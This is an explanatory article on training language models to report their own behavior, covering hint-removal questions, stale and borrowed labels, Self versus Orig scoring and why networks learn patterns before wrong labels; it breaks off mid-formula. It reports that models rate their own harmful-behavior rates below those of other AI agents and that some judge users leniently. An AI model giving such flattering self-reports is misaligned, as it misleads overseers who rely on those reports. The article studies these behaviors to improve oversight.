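# When models learn their own behavior instead of the labels they are given

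## Training a model to describe itself, and how its labels go wrong

A language model can give self-reports, which are answers to questions about its own behavior, such as whether it would have given someone else different advice or whether a remark in the prompt swayed its answer. Self-reports appeal to people who oversee AI systems because asking is easy and needs no special tools, but models give poor ones without training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, how its answers to exam questions would change if a hint in the prompt were removed. The model's replies were exactly right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% of the time after training on example replies.

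The examples used to train a model to describe itself are statements about the model, and some of them are usually wrong. They may be out of date, describe a different model, or contain mistakes. Even so, in some experiments the trained model's self-reports have matched its actual behavior better than they matched the statements it learned from. Researchers still dispute what causes this and how much labeling work it can save.

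### The hint question

A model might answer B to a four-option question from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, but switch to A when the line "Hint: A" is added at the end. The hint is the cue, the part of the prompt whose influence is being tested. A researcher then shows the model the question with the hint and asks, "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" This is a counterfactual question because it concerns a prompt different from the one the model has been given. It still has a definite answer, which anyone who can run the model can find by running it with and without the hint. Here, the correct answer is that it would change to B.

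Researchers make training examples by the same steps. They run the model with and without the hint and record the letter it gives each time. A short program compares the two letters and fills in a template sentence saying whether the response would change and which letter the model gives without the hint. This sentence is the label, the answer the model is trained to give. A self-report counts as an exact match only if it gets both the change and the letter right.

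Li and colleagues drew the hinted letter at random from the four options and arranged the prompts so that the answer changed in about half the cases. Without that balance, a model could score well by always giving the more common reply. The method also works for other cues. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) applied it to the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. They asked whether a model would still refuse a request if the description of the user's role were removed.

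### What training changes

A model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that turn a text into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained model in many small steps, using a further, smaller set of examples. The learning rate sets the size of each step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in this process. The original model is the checkpoint from before self-report training, and the labels usually come from its behavior. The current model is the model with its latest updated weights.

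Each step lowers a number called the loss. For labels the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

cross-entropy = −log p(label | question)

A model that gives the label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. At 0.5 the loss is 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so training pushes hardest where the model gives the label the lowest probability. The formula doesn't include whether the label is true, so the loss falls as the model learns to produce the label, even if it is false.

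The same weights produce the self-reports and the ordinary answers, so training on the first can disturb the second. One remedy is to add a penalty for drift. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL(original ‖ current) = Σ p_original(y) × log [p_original(y) / p_current(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. If the current model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.19, and if it gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.36. Identical probabilities give zero. Guo and colleagues computed this divergence on ordinary questions, multiplied it by a weight λ (lambda), and added the result, the behavior penalty, to the cross-entropy on the self-report labels. With λ at zero, the loss does not penalize changes in the ordinary answers.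 A larger λ keeps those answers closer to the original model's, though they can still change.

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, or it can freeze the weights and train a small addition to them, usually a low-rank adapter (LoRA). A LoRA adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of weights, and training changes only the thin ones. Their width is called the rank. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 32 for it holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Adapters save memory and also restrict the kinds of change training can make.

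### Four ways a label can be false

In the running example, the label was true when the researchers made it. Suppose that after some training the model no longer follows the hint and answers B with or without it. The label "would change to B" is now stale, because it is no longer true of the model learning from it. Other labels are false from the start.

Random error arises because most systems draw each answer from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different letters on different runs. If a model answers A on 80% of runs with the hint, B on the other 20%, and always B without it, then a label built from one run each way will wrongly say "would not change" one time in five. Taking the majority of five runs lowers that error rate to about 6%. Li and colleagues avoided this randomness by recording the model's single most likely next token, which is possible when the answer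 is one letter.

Longer answers leave no such shortcut. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts taken largely from real conversations and measured how often a behavior appeared before and after. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. For their larger training set, they sampled ten responses per prompt, which gives a rate near 50% a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Their thresholds allow for this: they counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 or less. They made no labels from the edits in between. Scoring adds further error when a second model judges the answers. In the drift tests in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift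 in Language Models* (2026), though, most of the noise came from the tested model's own variability, and adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

Many labels can go stale during training. Guo and colleagues counted how often the model in training still gave the original model's answers both with and without the hint. That share fell to about 54% without a behavior penalty and settled near 86% with one, so even with the penalty about one item in seven had changed. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models on records of their own behavior and found that the amount of change varied a good deal between models. On a measure of acquiescence, the tendency to agree, Gemma-4-31B shifted by only 0.05 but Llama-3.3-70B shifted by 0.27, so Llama's self-reports partly described how it behaved before training.

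A more detailed label has more ways to become wrong as the model changes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer open questions about itself, then collected fresh answers from it to 120 of the training prompts. Of the labels that predicted a fact about the coming answer, 70% still applied. Of the longer labels, which explained an answer written under a hidden instruction (to talk like a pirate, say), 34% still fully applied, and many of the others were partly true. Part of the reason for the loss was that the model had begun to write shorter answers, some under 20 tokens, which left little for a label to describe. Ordinary variation between runs may also account for some of it, but there is no matching count for fresh answers from the original model to compare against.

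Borrowed labels describe a different model from the one being trained. One set of labels could then serve many models, but Guo and colleagues found that labels made from Qwen3-8B and from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed on only 53% of the hint questions. Nearly half of Llama's labels would therefore be false for Qwen. Unlike random errors, these false labels follow a pattern, because each one is true of Llama.

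The last source of error is the labeler. When the behavior is more than a single letter, somebody has to describe it, and labelers tend to repeat their mistakes. Guo and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a reply was a refusal, so any quirk in how that model judges refusals carries over into the labels. The Qwen project had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write questions and answers about sampled responses. In 3.9% of examples, Haiku's answer contained a quotation of 60 characters or more from a different response to the same prompt, and the researchers left these examples in. Using a model's own self-descriptions as labels would save work, but it would also train the model to repeat their flattering bias. On tests where a high rate means harmful behavior, Blandfort and Pawar found that models put their own rates about 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for "capable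 AI agents in general".

More sampling reduces random error but not a labeler's consistent mistakes, which a model can learn as easily as the truth. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues scored models only against the measured effects of the edits. Their pipeline also wrote an explanation of each behavior, often a persuasive one, but they expected many of these explanations to be partly wrong.

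### The regeneration problem

Unlike the other errors, staleness is caused by the training itself. Labels that were perfect at the start can become partly false as training changes the model's behavior. In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li lists this among the main obstacles to training self-reports at scale and describes three options: regenerate the labels on the fly as training proceeds, regenerate them periodically, or train on the original labels and "hope behavior doesn't shift too dramatically".

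Fresh labels for the hint question take little compute, since each needs only two short runs, and Guo and colleagues rebuilt theirs at every step in one experiment. Labels for other questions can be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $26,000 in fees on the 28,330 investigations behind one training run, not counting the cost of running the model under study, and relabeling ten times would cost roughly ten times as much. Relabeling at intervals also raises what Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed-point problem. Each new round of training can change the behavior again, so the labels will come to match it only if the changes shrink from one round to the next. Gemma's behavior hardly drifted, and its labels nearly matched it after one round.

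Most projects try to keep the model's behavior from changing during training, so that its labels are more likely to stay accurate. The behavior penalty is one way to do this. The researchers on the Qwen project used another, on-policy distillation, in which the model in training writes answers and the loss pulls its probabilities toward the original model's. They feared that the model would otherwise learn to describe "an assistant that no longer exists". A simpler option is to change the goal. Li and colleagues set out to explain the original model, accepted that the explainer would come to differ from it, and conceded that this was not self-explanation in the strict sense.

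### Two answer keys

Once the current model behaves differently from the original, a self-report can be right about one and wrong about the other, so Guo and colleagues grade each report twice. The Self score is the share of reports that match the current model's behavior, which they measure by running that model with and without the cue. The Orig score is the share that match the original model's behavior, which the labels were based on. Both scores use questions the model did not see in training.

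A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows how the scores relate. The correct reply is the same for both models on 85 questions and different on the other 15, which form the disagreement subset. (If, with the hint, the current model answers C where the original answered A, but both answer B without the hint, the correct reply for both is "would change to B", so the question stays among the 85.) Suppose the trained model's reports are right on 80 of the 85. On the other 15, they match the current model 9 times, the original model 4 times and neither model twice.

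| | Matches current model | Matches original model |
|---|---|---|
| 85 items where the models agree | 80 | 80 |
| 15 items where they disagree | 9 | 4 |
| Score out of 100 | Self = 89 | Orig = 84 |

On the 85 items the two answer keys are identical, so every hit there counts once in each score and drops out of the subtraction. Only the disagreement subset is left. If D is its share of all the items, s the share of the subset on which the report matches the current model, and o the share on which it matches the original, then

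Self − Orig = D × (s − o)

In the example, the gap is 0.15 × (9/15 − 4/15) = 0.05, or five points. With D at 15%, the gap can never exceed 15 points, however well the model describes itself, and if the model's behavior has not changed, there is no gap. A five-point gap could also come from 50 disagreements on which the reports match the current model 35% of the time and the original 25%, which would be a much weaker lean toward the model's own behavior. The hit rates on the disagreements are therefore more informative than the two total scores. Even a model that only recites the original's replies can have a high Self score. If it gave the original's reply on all 15 disagreements, its Self score would still be 80, and its Orig score would be 95.

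Guo and colleagues use the term "introspective coupling" for a Self score that is higher than the Orig score after training on fixed labels. They found it in several tasks when they used the behavior penalty. There are four competing explanations. According to the noise-filtering account, a network learns the regular pattern in its labels before it fits the exceptions, so for a time it predicts the true answer even where the label is wrong. The self-distillation account is based on the labels coming from an earlier copy of the same model, since training on such outputs can average away their errors. According to the shared-computation account, the model produces its self-report through the same internal steps as its ordinary answer, so a change in the answer carries over to the report. According to the imitation account, the model has learned only to predict what its labeler would say, so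 its self-descriptions are correct where the labeler's answers would have been.

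## The experiment in which reports matched behavior better than labels

The four accounts are competing explanations of one set of experiments. Guo and colleagues made the labels once, from the original model, and never refreshed them, which required the least work of the options Li had listed for dealing with stale labels. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, changed its behavior during training, so some of the labels became false. Its reports still matched its new behavior better than they matched the labels.

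Earlier work on the hint question could not have detected this, because Li and colleagues graded their trained model only against the original model's behavior. The 83.4% they reported is therefore an Orig score, and there is no Self score to compare it with.

### Four steps and one loss

Guo and colleagues first ran the original model on each prompt with and without the cue and turned each pair of answers into a label. They then fine-tuned all of the model's weights on these labels, using the behavior penalty to keep its ordinary answers close to the original's. Next, they ran the trained model with and without the cue and made a new answer key from its behavior. Finally, they asked the trained model the counterfactual questions and graded its reports against both the original labels and the new key. They used the new key only for grading, so no training label came from the changed behavior.

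In the running example, the label reads "would change to B". If the trained model answers B both times, the new key reads "would not change from B". A report that matches the new key counts toward the Self score and against the Orig score.

The full training loss joins the two parts described earlier:

loss = E[−log p_current(e | q)] + λ × E[KL(p_original(y | x) ‖ p_current(y | x))]

E is the average over the training data. In the first part, q is a question about the model's behavior and e is its label. In the second, x is an ordinary prompt, with or without the cue, and y is an answer to it. Guo and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main runs and to 0 for comparison. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.5 and its ordinary answers diverge by 0.19 from the original model's, the loss is 0.69 + 0.19 = 0.88 with the penalty and 0.69 without it.

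Both parts of this loss use the original model as the target. The first rewards describing the original's behavior correctly, and the second rewards behaving the same way. Neither uses the current model's own answers as a target. A model that did both perfectly, on new prompts as well as old ones, would have equal Self and Orig scores, because its behavior would be identical to the original's. The scores can differ only because training falls short of this, and either one could be higher.

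### What the two metrics count

The Self and Orig scores use a grade the researchers call Explanation Match. It is the share of held-out questions (those kept out of training) on which the report is the same as the sentence in the answer key.

A second metric, Behavioral Match, measures how far the ordinary answers have drifted:

Behavioral Match = (1/N) × Σ [same answer with the cue] × [same answer without the cue]

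Each bracket is 1 if the current and original models agree and 0 if they don't, and the sum runs over N held-out prompts. Because the brackets multiply, a prompt counts only when the models agree both with and without the cue. Two models that agree on 90% of prompts with the cue and 90% without it could have a Behavioral Match anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on whether the disagreements fall on the same prompts. When both answers agree, the correct report is also the same for both models, so the share of prompts in the disagreement subset can't exceed the share that fail this test.

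The template allows little besides a prediction. The hint question has eight possible replies, each combining "would change" or "would not change" with one of four letters. A correct reply identifies what the model would do without the hint. It does not explain why the model followed the hint, and the model was not asked to.

### Hints, moral judgments and refusals

The hint task, called Hint-MMLU, uses all 14,042 four-option questions in MMLU's test set. Nine-tenths went into training, leaving about 1,400 for grading.

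For a task with higher social stakes, Guo and colleagues used r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The model reads one of 24,966 stories and answers either "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole". Here the cue is a system prompt that tells the model to read a situation from a Reddit post and judge the person in it. A model that tends to flatter its user may judge more leniently when the story seems to be the user's own than when it seems to be someone else's. The question is whether the verdict would change without the system prompt.

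The refusal task combines 14,624 harmless requests from FalseReject, a collection for testing whether models refuse too readily, with 8,812 harmful ones from WildJailbreak. The cue is a system prompt, written by OpenAI's GPT-5, that gives the user's role. Some prompts are meant to push the model toward refusing (the user is an assistant in a children's after-school homework program) and others toward complying (the user is a certified sex-ed teacher preparing materials for adults). The researchers held out another 1,187 requests from each collection for grading. This is the hardest of the tasks because the model writes a free-form reply and a second model has to judge whether it is a refusal.

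This experiment is also the most lopsided, because safety training had made Qwen's refusals so steady that "would change to refusal" was hardly ever the correct reply, and the trained model never learned to give it. The method requires behavior that varies, since otherwise nearly every label is the same sentence. Li and colleagues had to work around this in their hint task by wording the hint differently for each model. They used "The answer is B" for Qwen, but told Llama that B was the answer to "the previous, unrelated question", so that both outcomes would be common enough to learn from.

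Guo and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so their results don't show whether a model that has learned to report on hints could also report on refusals, or on anything else it was not trained to describe.

### Which behavior the reports matched

Without training, Qwen3-8B's reports matched its behavior on only 14% to 18% of questions across the three tasks. This was with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Random guessing would score 12.5% on the hint task, which has eight possible replies, and 25% on the other two tasks, which have four. The untrained model therefore did worse than chance on those two tasks.

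A tendency to report no change may explain some of this. In the study by Li and colleagues, removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on 929 of 1,395 test questions, about two-thirds, even though they had tried to balance the set. The untrained model reported a change only 8.6% of the time.

After the model was trained with the behavior penalty, its reports on Hint-MMLU matched the current model about 88% of the time and the original model 78.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues found a gap in the same direction on the other two tasks. The gap comes entirely from the disagreement subset, so the clearest figure is how often reports on that subset matched the current model.

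| Task | Training prompts | Held-out prompts | Disagreements where the report matched the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-MMLU | about 12,600 | about 1,400 | 79% |
| AITA | about 22,500 | about 2,500 | 82% |
| Refusal | 23,436 | 2,374 | 63% |

Rearranging the formula for the gap gives a rough size for the disagreement subset on Hint-MMLU: D = (Self − Orig) / (s − o). The gap is about 9.5 points, s is 0.79, and o, the share of reports matching the original model, must lie between 0 and 0.21. D is therefore between 12% and 16% of the held-out questions, or roughly 170 to 230 of them. This is consistent with the Behavioral Match of about 80% on this task, which allows a D of up to 20%. With so few questions, the 79% has a margin of error of around six points, but even the low end, about 73%, is well above an even split.

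By the same arithmetic, an overall accuracy of 88% means the model's reports were right on about 90% of the questions where the correct answer was the same for both models. Its reports were about ten points less accurate where training had changed its behavior, so they reflected most of the change but not all of it.

The weaker result on refusals may partly reflect noise in the answer keys. Suppose the original and current models would each refuse a request half the time. One sampled reply from each can easily differ, which puts the request in the disagreement subset even though the model's tendency to refuse it hasn't changed. Reports on such requests should match each model about equally often, so they would move the figure toward an even split. It is unclear how many of the refusal disagreements are of this kind.

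All the scores come from held-out questions, for which the model had never seen a label. It learned from labels on other questions, and on the new ones its replies matched its own behavior better than they matched the replies that the same labeling procedure would have produced. When Guo and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, its subtitle was "LMs Explain Themselves Better Than Training Targets". This could suggest that the model read a false label and rejected it, but the scores don't measure how it treats the particular false labels in its training set.

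The scores also don't show whether the reports followed the behavior or training on reports pulled the behavior toward them, since the same weights produce both. Guo and colleagues get closer to an answer in experiments that use additional training data to change the behavior separately. They call a report "introspective" if it matches the model's own outputs, and they don't claim that the model has "metacognitive awareness" or complete access to its internal computations.

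### Training without the penalty

With λ set to 0, the result reversed on all three tasks. The model's reports matched the original model better than the current one, as expected if it had simply learned its labels.

Both sets of runs used the same labels and starting model, but they differed in how far the model's behavior moved. On Hint-MMLU, the model without the penalty drifted sharply from the original within the first 1,000 training steps, almost entirely in its answers to prompts that contained the hint. The letter named in a report is the answer without the hint, so reports that reflected this drift would have changed mainly in whether they predicted a change. Instead, the model kept describing how the original had responded to hints.

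This result is hard to explain if models report on themselves automatically. Each model used one set of weights for both its reports and its answers, and both models had drifted from the original, but only the one that drifted less described itself better than it described the original. Guo and colleagues suspected that the penalty mattered because it kept most of the labels true during training, and they tested this by varying the accuracy of the labels directly.

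A model trained on fixed labels can give reports that look accurate when they aren't. An evaluator who grades them only against the original answer key would see a respectable score in both conditions, and would find the failure only by running the trained model again and building a new key.

### Could the new behavior just be easier to describe?

A Self score can rise without any gain in self-knowledge if the behavior becomes simpler. For example, if training had taught Qwen to ignore every hint, "would not change" would always be correct, and Qwen could score well by giving that reply every time. Guo and colleagues checked for this by counting how often each of the eight replies was correct for the original model and for the trained one. The shares were roughly the same, and the same replies were correct at least once for both models, so the behavior had not collapsed onto one answer.

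The reports themselves could still have been lopsided. If removing the hint changes the answer on two-thirds of questions, a model that always reports a change gets that half of its reply right two-thirds of the time. The researchers therefore scored each kind of prediction separately with F1, a measure that combines precision P (how often a prediction of this kind is right) with recall R (how many of the real cases it catches):

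F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model that always reports a change has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1 on changes, which gives a misleadingly high F1 of 0.8. Its F1 on "would not change" is zero because it never makes that prediction. Qwen's trained reports scored above 88% on both kinds of prediction when graded against its own behavior, so they distinguished the questions where the hint mattered from those where it didn't. The reports also named the right letter more often when graded against the model's own behavior than against the original model's.

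On AITA, the trained model's F1 score was much lower for predicting changes than for predicting no change when its predictions were graded against the original model's verdicts. The two scores were about equal when the predictions were graded against its own verdicts. A model that just repeated the most common label would not produce that pattern.

These checks don't rule out that the new behavior, though varied, follows a more regular rule than the old. Qwen3-8B answers about 73% of MMLU questions correctly. If training had made its answers without the hint more accurate, any model that knew the subject matter could describe them better by naming the correct letter. Training might also have made its answers more decisive, leaving fewer close calls for a report to get wrong.

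To test for this, Guo and colleagues made new labels from the trained model's behavior and used them to train a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B. They set the behavior penalty to keep the copy's answers close to the trained model's. The copy's reports matched the trained model's behavior 78.5% of the time. The trained model had reached the same score on the original's behavior, so the new behavior was no easier to learn from labels than the old.

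The copy's score is also about ten points below the trained model's score on itself. The copy had the same architecture and starting weights, and its labels described the trained model's new behavior. The trained model had only labels that described its predecessor, yet it reported its own behavior more accurately. The regularity of the new behavior alone cannot explain this difference, because it would have helped the copy too.

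The copy is an imperfect stand-in for an outside observer, though. Its own behavior changed while it learned, and its reports came to match that behavior better than the behavior of the model it was supposed to describe. Guo and colleagues rightly regard this as a second case of introspective coupling, but it also means the copy was partly describing itself. An observer that did not also describe itself might have scored higher than 78.5%, and the trained model's advantage would then be smaller than ten points.

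### The same test on other models

Guo and colleagues repeated the hint experiment on four more models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the smaller Qwen3-4B, the larger Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Unlike the others, gpt-oss-20b is a mixture of experts, which passes each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. For all four, the reports matched the trained model's behavior better than the original model's, on exact matches and on the separate scores for the letter, for changes and for no change.

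Fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-32B would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers trained a LoRA adapter of rank 128 instead. The rank matters, since adapters of rank 80 or below did not produce the effect on Qwen3-8B. Most training took under eight hours on at most two Nvidia H200 processors, so many university groups could replicate the work.

The hint result held across five models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of Qwen3-8B, although three of the five belong to the Qwen3 family. The evidence on moral judgments and refusals comes only from Qwen3-8B.

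## First view: wrong labels are filtered out early in training

On the noise-filtering account, the result on self-reports is an ordinary effect of training on imperfect data. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the behavior penalty, most of the labels stayed true of the model as it changed, so a description of its current behavior fit most of the examples and the outdated labels were exceptions. If the model learned the common pattern first and training stopped before it learned the exceptions, its reports on new questions would match its behavior better than the original labels would. This explanation doesn't involve self-knowledge, and an image classifier can similarly learn to recognize deer in photographs mislabeled as cats.

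### Patterns before exceptions

*ChronoSelect* (2025), a paper on training with wrong labels, summarizes the two 2017 studies behind this idea. Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks could fit an entire training set even when its labels were random. Since such networks can evidently memorize wrong labels, it was unclear why they learn anything else from noisy data. Arpit and colleagues found that the order of learning explains this. Networks first learned simple patterns that held across many examples, and only later fitted the labels that contradicted them. Many methods for cleaning data now rely on this order and treat an example's label as probably correct if its loss stays low.

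In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. In the first phase, early learning, the network predicted the true class even for many mislabeled photographs. In the second, memorization, it learned to repeat the wrong labels. They also explained why the phases occur in this order.

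### A tug-of-war over one prediction

The cross-entropy loss explains much of this. On each example, a training step pushes the network's score for an answer by the amount y − p, where p is the probability the network gives that answer, and y is 1 if the label is that answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are two possible answers and 30% of the labels are wrong. Suppose too that the network can't yet tell one example from another, so it gives the true answer the same probability p every time. A correctly labeled example pushes p up with strength 1 − p, and a wrongly labeled one pushes it down with strength p. Averaged over the training set, the pushes are:

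upward push = 0.7 × (1 − p)

downward push = 0.3 × p

net push = 0.7 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × p = 0.7 − p

| Probability p of the true answer | Push from correct labels | Push from wrong labels | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 up | 0.15 down | 0.20 up |
| 0.7 | 0.21 up | 0.21 down | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 up | 0.27 down | 0.20 down |

At the start, when p is 0.5, the correct labels together push more than twice as hard as the wrong ones. The pushes balance when p reaches 0.7, the share of labels that are correct. If p were 0.9, each wrong label would push nine times as hard as each correct one, so the wrong labels would pull the shared prediction back down despite being outnumbered.

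At the balance point, the network assigns the true answer the higher probability on every example, including the 30% with wrong labels. It would therefore make no mistakes if it always gave its most probable answer, but it would be right only 70% of the time if it sampled its answers from those probabilities.

The loss can fall further only if the network memorizes individual examples, using details specific to each one to raise p where the label is correct and lower it where the label is wrong. As it does this, the correctly labeled examples contribute less to each update because the network already predicts their labels, and the mislabeled ones account for a growing share.

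### The proof in a linear model

Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur even in a very simple classifier. Their data form two round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, centered on opposite sides of the origin along a direction v. The classifier has to learn which cloud each point belongs to. With probability Δ, a coin flip replaces the true label. Half of the coin flips give the right label, so the share of wrong labels is Δ/2.

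The classifier is a single direction in the same space, and it assigns each point to a cloud based on which side of the origin the point lies along that direction. The classifier starts out random, so in a space with many dimensions it is almost perpendicular to v. Its first predictions therefore give the two clouds nearly equal probability, and all the points push on it with about the same strength. Each correctly labeled point pushes it toward v and each wrongly labeled one pushes it away, so the average push along v is 1 − Δ. With 30% of the labels wrong, Δ is 0.6 and the average push is 0.4, which is the 0.7 from the correct labels minus the 0.3 from the wrong ones. The points also push in other directions, which depend on where each point lies in its cloud and are largely unrelated to one another.

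For tight enough clouds, the classifier's accuracy on the mislabeled points, measured against their true labels, rises from about one-half to more than 99.99% in this phase. The pushes from correctly labeled points then shrink while those from mislabeled points grow. Because the space has nearly as many dimensions as there are points, directions other than v can separate the points according to their wrong labels. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorizes all the wrong labels.

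The theorem holds for any Δ below 1, so only slightly more than half of the labels need to be correct. It covers only the linear model. In deep networks, wrong labels enter the update through the same difference between prediction and label. Liu and colleagues saw the same two phases in these networks but left a proof to future work.

### A remedy, and one that fails

If early predictions are mostly right, they can serve as a defense against the labels that come to dominate later. Liu and colleagues kept a running average t of the network's past predictions for each example, and added a term to the loss that rewards agreement with it:

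loss = cross-entropy + w × average of log(1 − Σ p(c) × t(c))

The sum runs over the classes c, and w sets the strength of the term. When the prediction and the running average favor the same class, the sum approaches 1 and the logarithm becomes strongly negative, which lowers the loss.

In the two-answer example, let p and t both be 0.9 for the true answer, and let w be 2. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the new term then adds an upward push of 0.8 on every example. This shrinks the downward push on a wrongly labeled example from 0.9 to 0.1 and increases the upward push on a correctly labeled one from 0.1 to 0.9, so the network keeps learning from correctly labeled examples that would otherwise have stopped contributing. On CIFAR-10, adding the term raised accuracy on new photographs from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% label noise, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% noise.

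The researchers also tried penalizing the KL divergence between the predictions and the running average, but this only delayed memorization. The penalty has zero gradient while the prediction equals the average, so it counteracts a wrong label only after the label has moved the prediction. The average then follows the prediction, and the penalty weakens.

The behavior penalty in the self-report experiments is also a KL divergence, but its target never changes. It applies only to ordinary answers, so it can't stop a false label from affecting the reports. On the noise-filtering account, the penalty helps by making fewer labels false.

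### How well early learning ignores wrong labels

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured the two phases. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and replaced a chosen share of the labels with random wrong digits. They did ten runs at each noise level, each lasting 200 epochs (passes through the training set).

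| Share of labels wrong | Mislabeled images given their true digit at epoch 5 | Best accuracy on new images | Accuracy on new images at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the network repeated at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete between epochs 18 and 23. By the end of training, it had memorized 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. Accuracy on new images peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorization began, and then fell to near the share of correct labels in the training set.

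These results show the same pattern as the self-report experiments, even though a digit classifier has no self to report on. At its best epoch, the network trained with 40% wrong labels gives the true digit for 96.5% of new images. If someone relabeled those images with the same error rate, the network would match only about 58% of the new labels (0.965 × 0.6, plus a few chance matches). It therefore agrees with the truth far more often than with the faulty labeling process it learned from. In the self-report experiments, the model's current behavior corresponds to the true digit and the original model's behavior to the faulty labels, so the same gap appears as a Self score above an Orig score.

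Language models also learn patterns before exceptions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) followed models trained on arithmetic that included wrong sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, giving correct sums even for problems with wrong training labels, and memorized the wrong sums later. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward when its answer matches the label. Early in training, correct answers become more probable even on wrongly labeled problems. The researchers used this to repair labels during training. When a model's most common answer to a problem kept becoming more common, they made that answer the new label.

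Self-report training has a further advantage because nearly all of its labels are true at the start, and a network that has already learned from good labels is slower to learn a wrong one. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, trained two image classifiers on a single photograph of a deer labeled "cat". The first had learned from correct labels and was 95% accurate on new photographs. It took 99 steps to memorize the wrong label, while the second, which had learned from data with 50% label noise and was 58% accurate, took two steps.

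### When the wrong labels come first

Networks can also learn wrong labels faster than correct ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112. They replaced some of the answers with random wrong ones. With several training algorithms, accuracy in the earliest epochs rose faster on the wrong labels than on the correct ones.

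Most training computes each step from a small batch of examples, but Liu and Lu used the whole training set at every step. Such a full-batch update is the sum of a part g_c from the correctly labeled examples and a part g_w from the wrongly labeled ones. For a small step, the speed at which each group's loss falls, per example, is proportional to:

speed on correct labels = g_c · (g_c + g_w) / N_c

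speed on wrong labels = g_w · (g_c + g_w) / N_w

N_c and N_w are the sizes of the groups, and the dot product measures how closely the directions of two pushes match. Liu and Lu found that the two parts partly opposed each other, but the combined update still reduced the loss on both groups. They argue that the wrong labels can gain more per example because there are fewer of them.

Group size can't be the whole reason, since a conflict between the two parts hurts the smaller group more per example. The pushes from wrong labels must also reinforce each other more than those from correct labels do. This is plausible for modular addition, because each first number in the full table of sums occurs exactly once with every possible answer. The first number alone therefore gives no clue to the answer, and the early pushes from correct labels partly cancel. The rule is hard to find, and until the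 network finds it, a correct label is as arbitrary as a wrong one. Liu and Lu's networks fitted their training data quickly but became accurate on new sums only much later.

Full batches make wrong labels easier to fit because the same ones push the model in the same direction at every step. With small batches, each step uses different wrong labels, and a change that helps fit one set seldom helps fit the next. Liu and Lu expect the reversal to weaken or disappear with small batches. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256 images.

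Liu and Lu also report the reversal on MNIST, but the evidence there is weak. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after the first epoch, which was a single update because training was full-batch. A network that gives the true digit 2.86% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the nine wrong digits would match 10.8% of random wrong labels by chance. The network was therefore worse than chance at recognizing digits, and there is no sign in these figures that it had memorized anything. After the next update, it matched 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones.

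The arithmetic result still limits the noise-filtering account to cases where the shared pattern is easier to learn than the individual exceptions. Self-reports on the hint task probably meet this condition better than modular addition, because the model can already answer the exam questions it has to describe.

Liu and Lu also found that a network can learn the rule and still give wrong answers. They decomposed each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest. In networks trained with 80% wrong labels, this removed most of the memorized answers and brought accuracy on new sums close to 100%. By analogy, a model that repeats stale labels might still have learned an accurate description of itself.

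### How many labels can be wrong

If the errors are random, a simple rule gives the most that early learning can tolerate. Let there be K possible answers, let a share q of the labels be correct, and let the errors fall evenly on the other K − 1 answers. Each wrong answer then appears on a share (1 − q)/(K − 1) of the labels. The true answer is the most common one if

q > (1 − q)/(K − 1)

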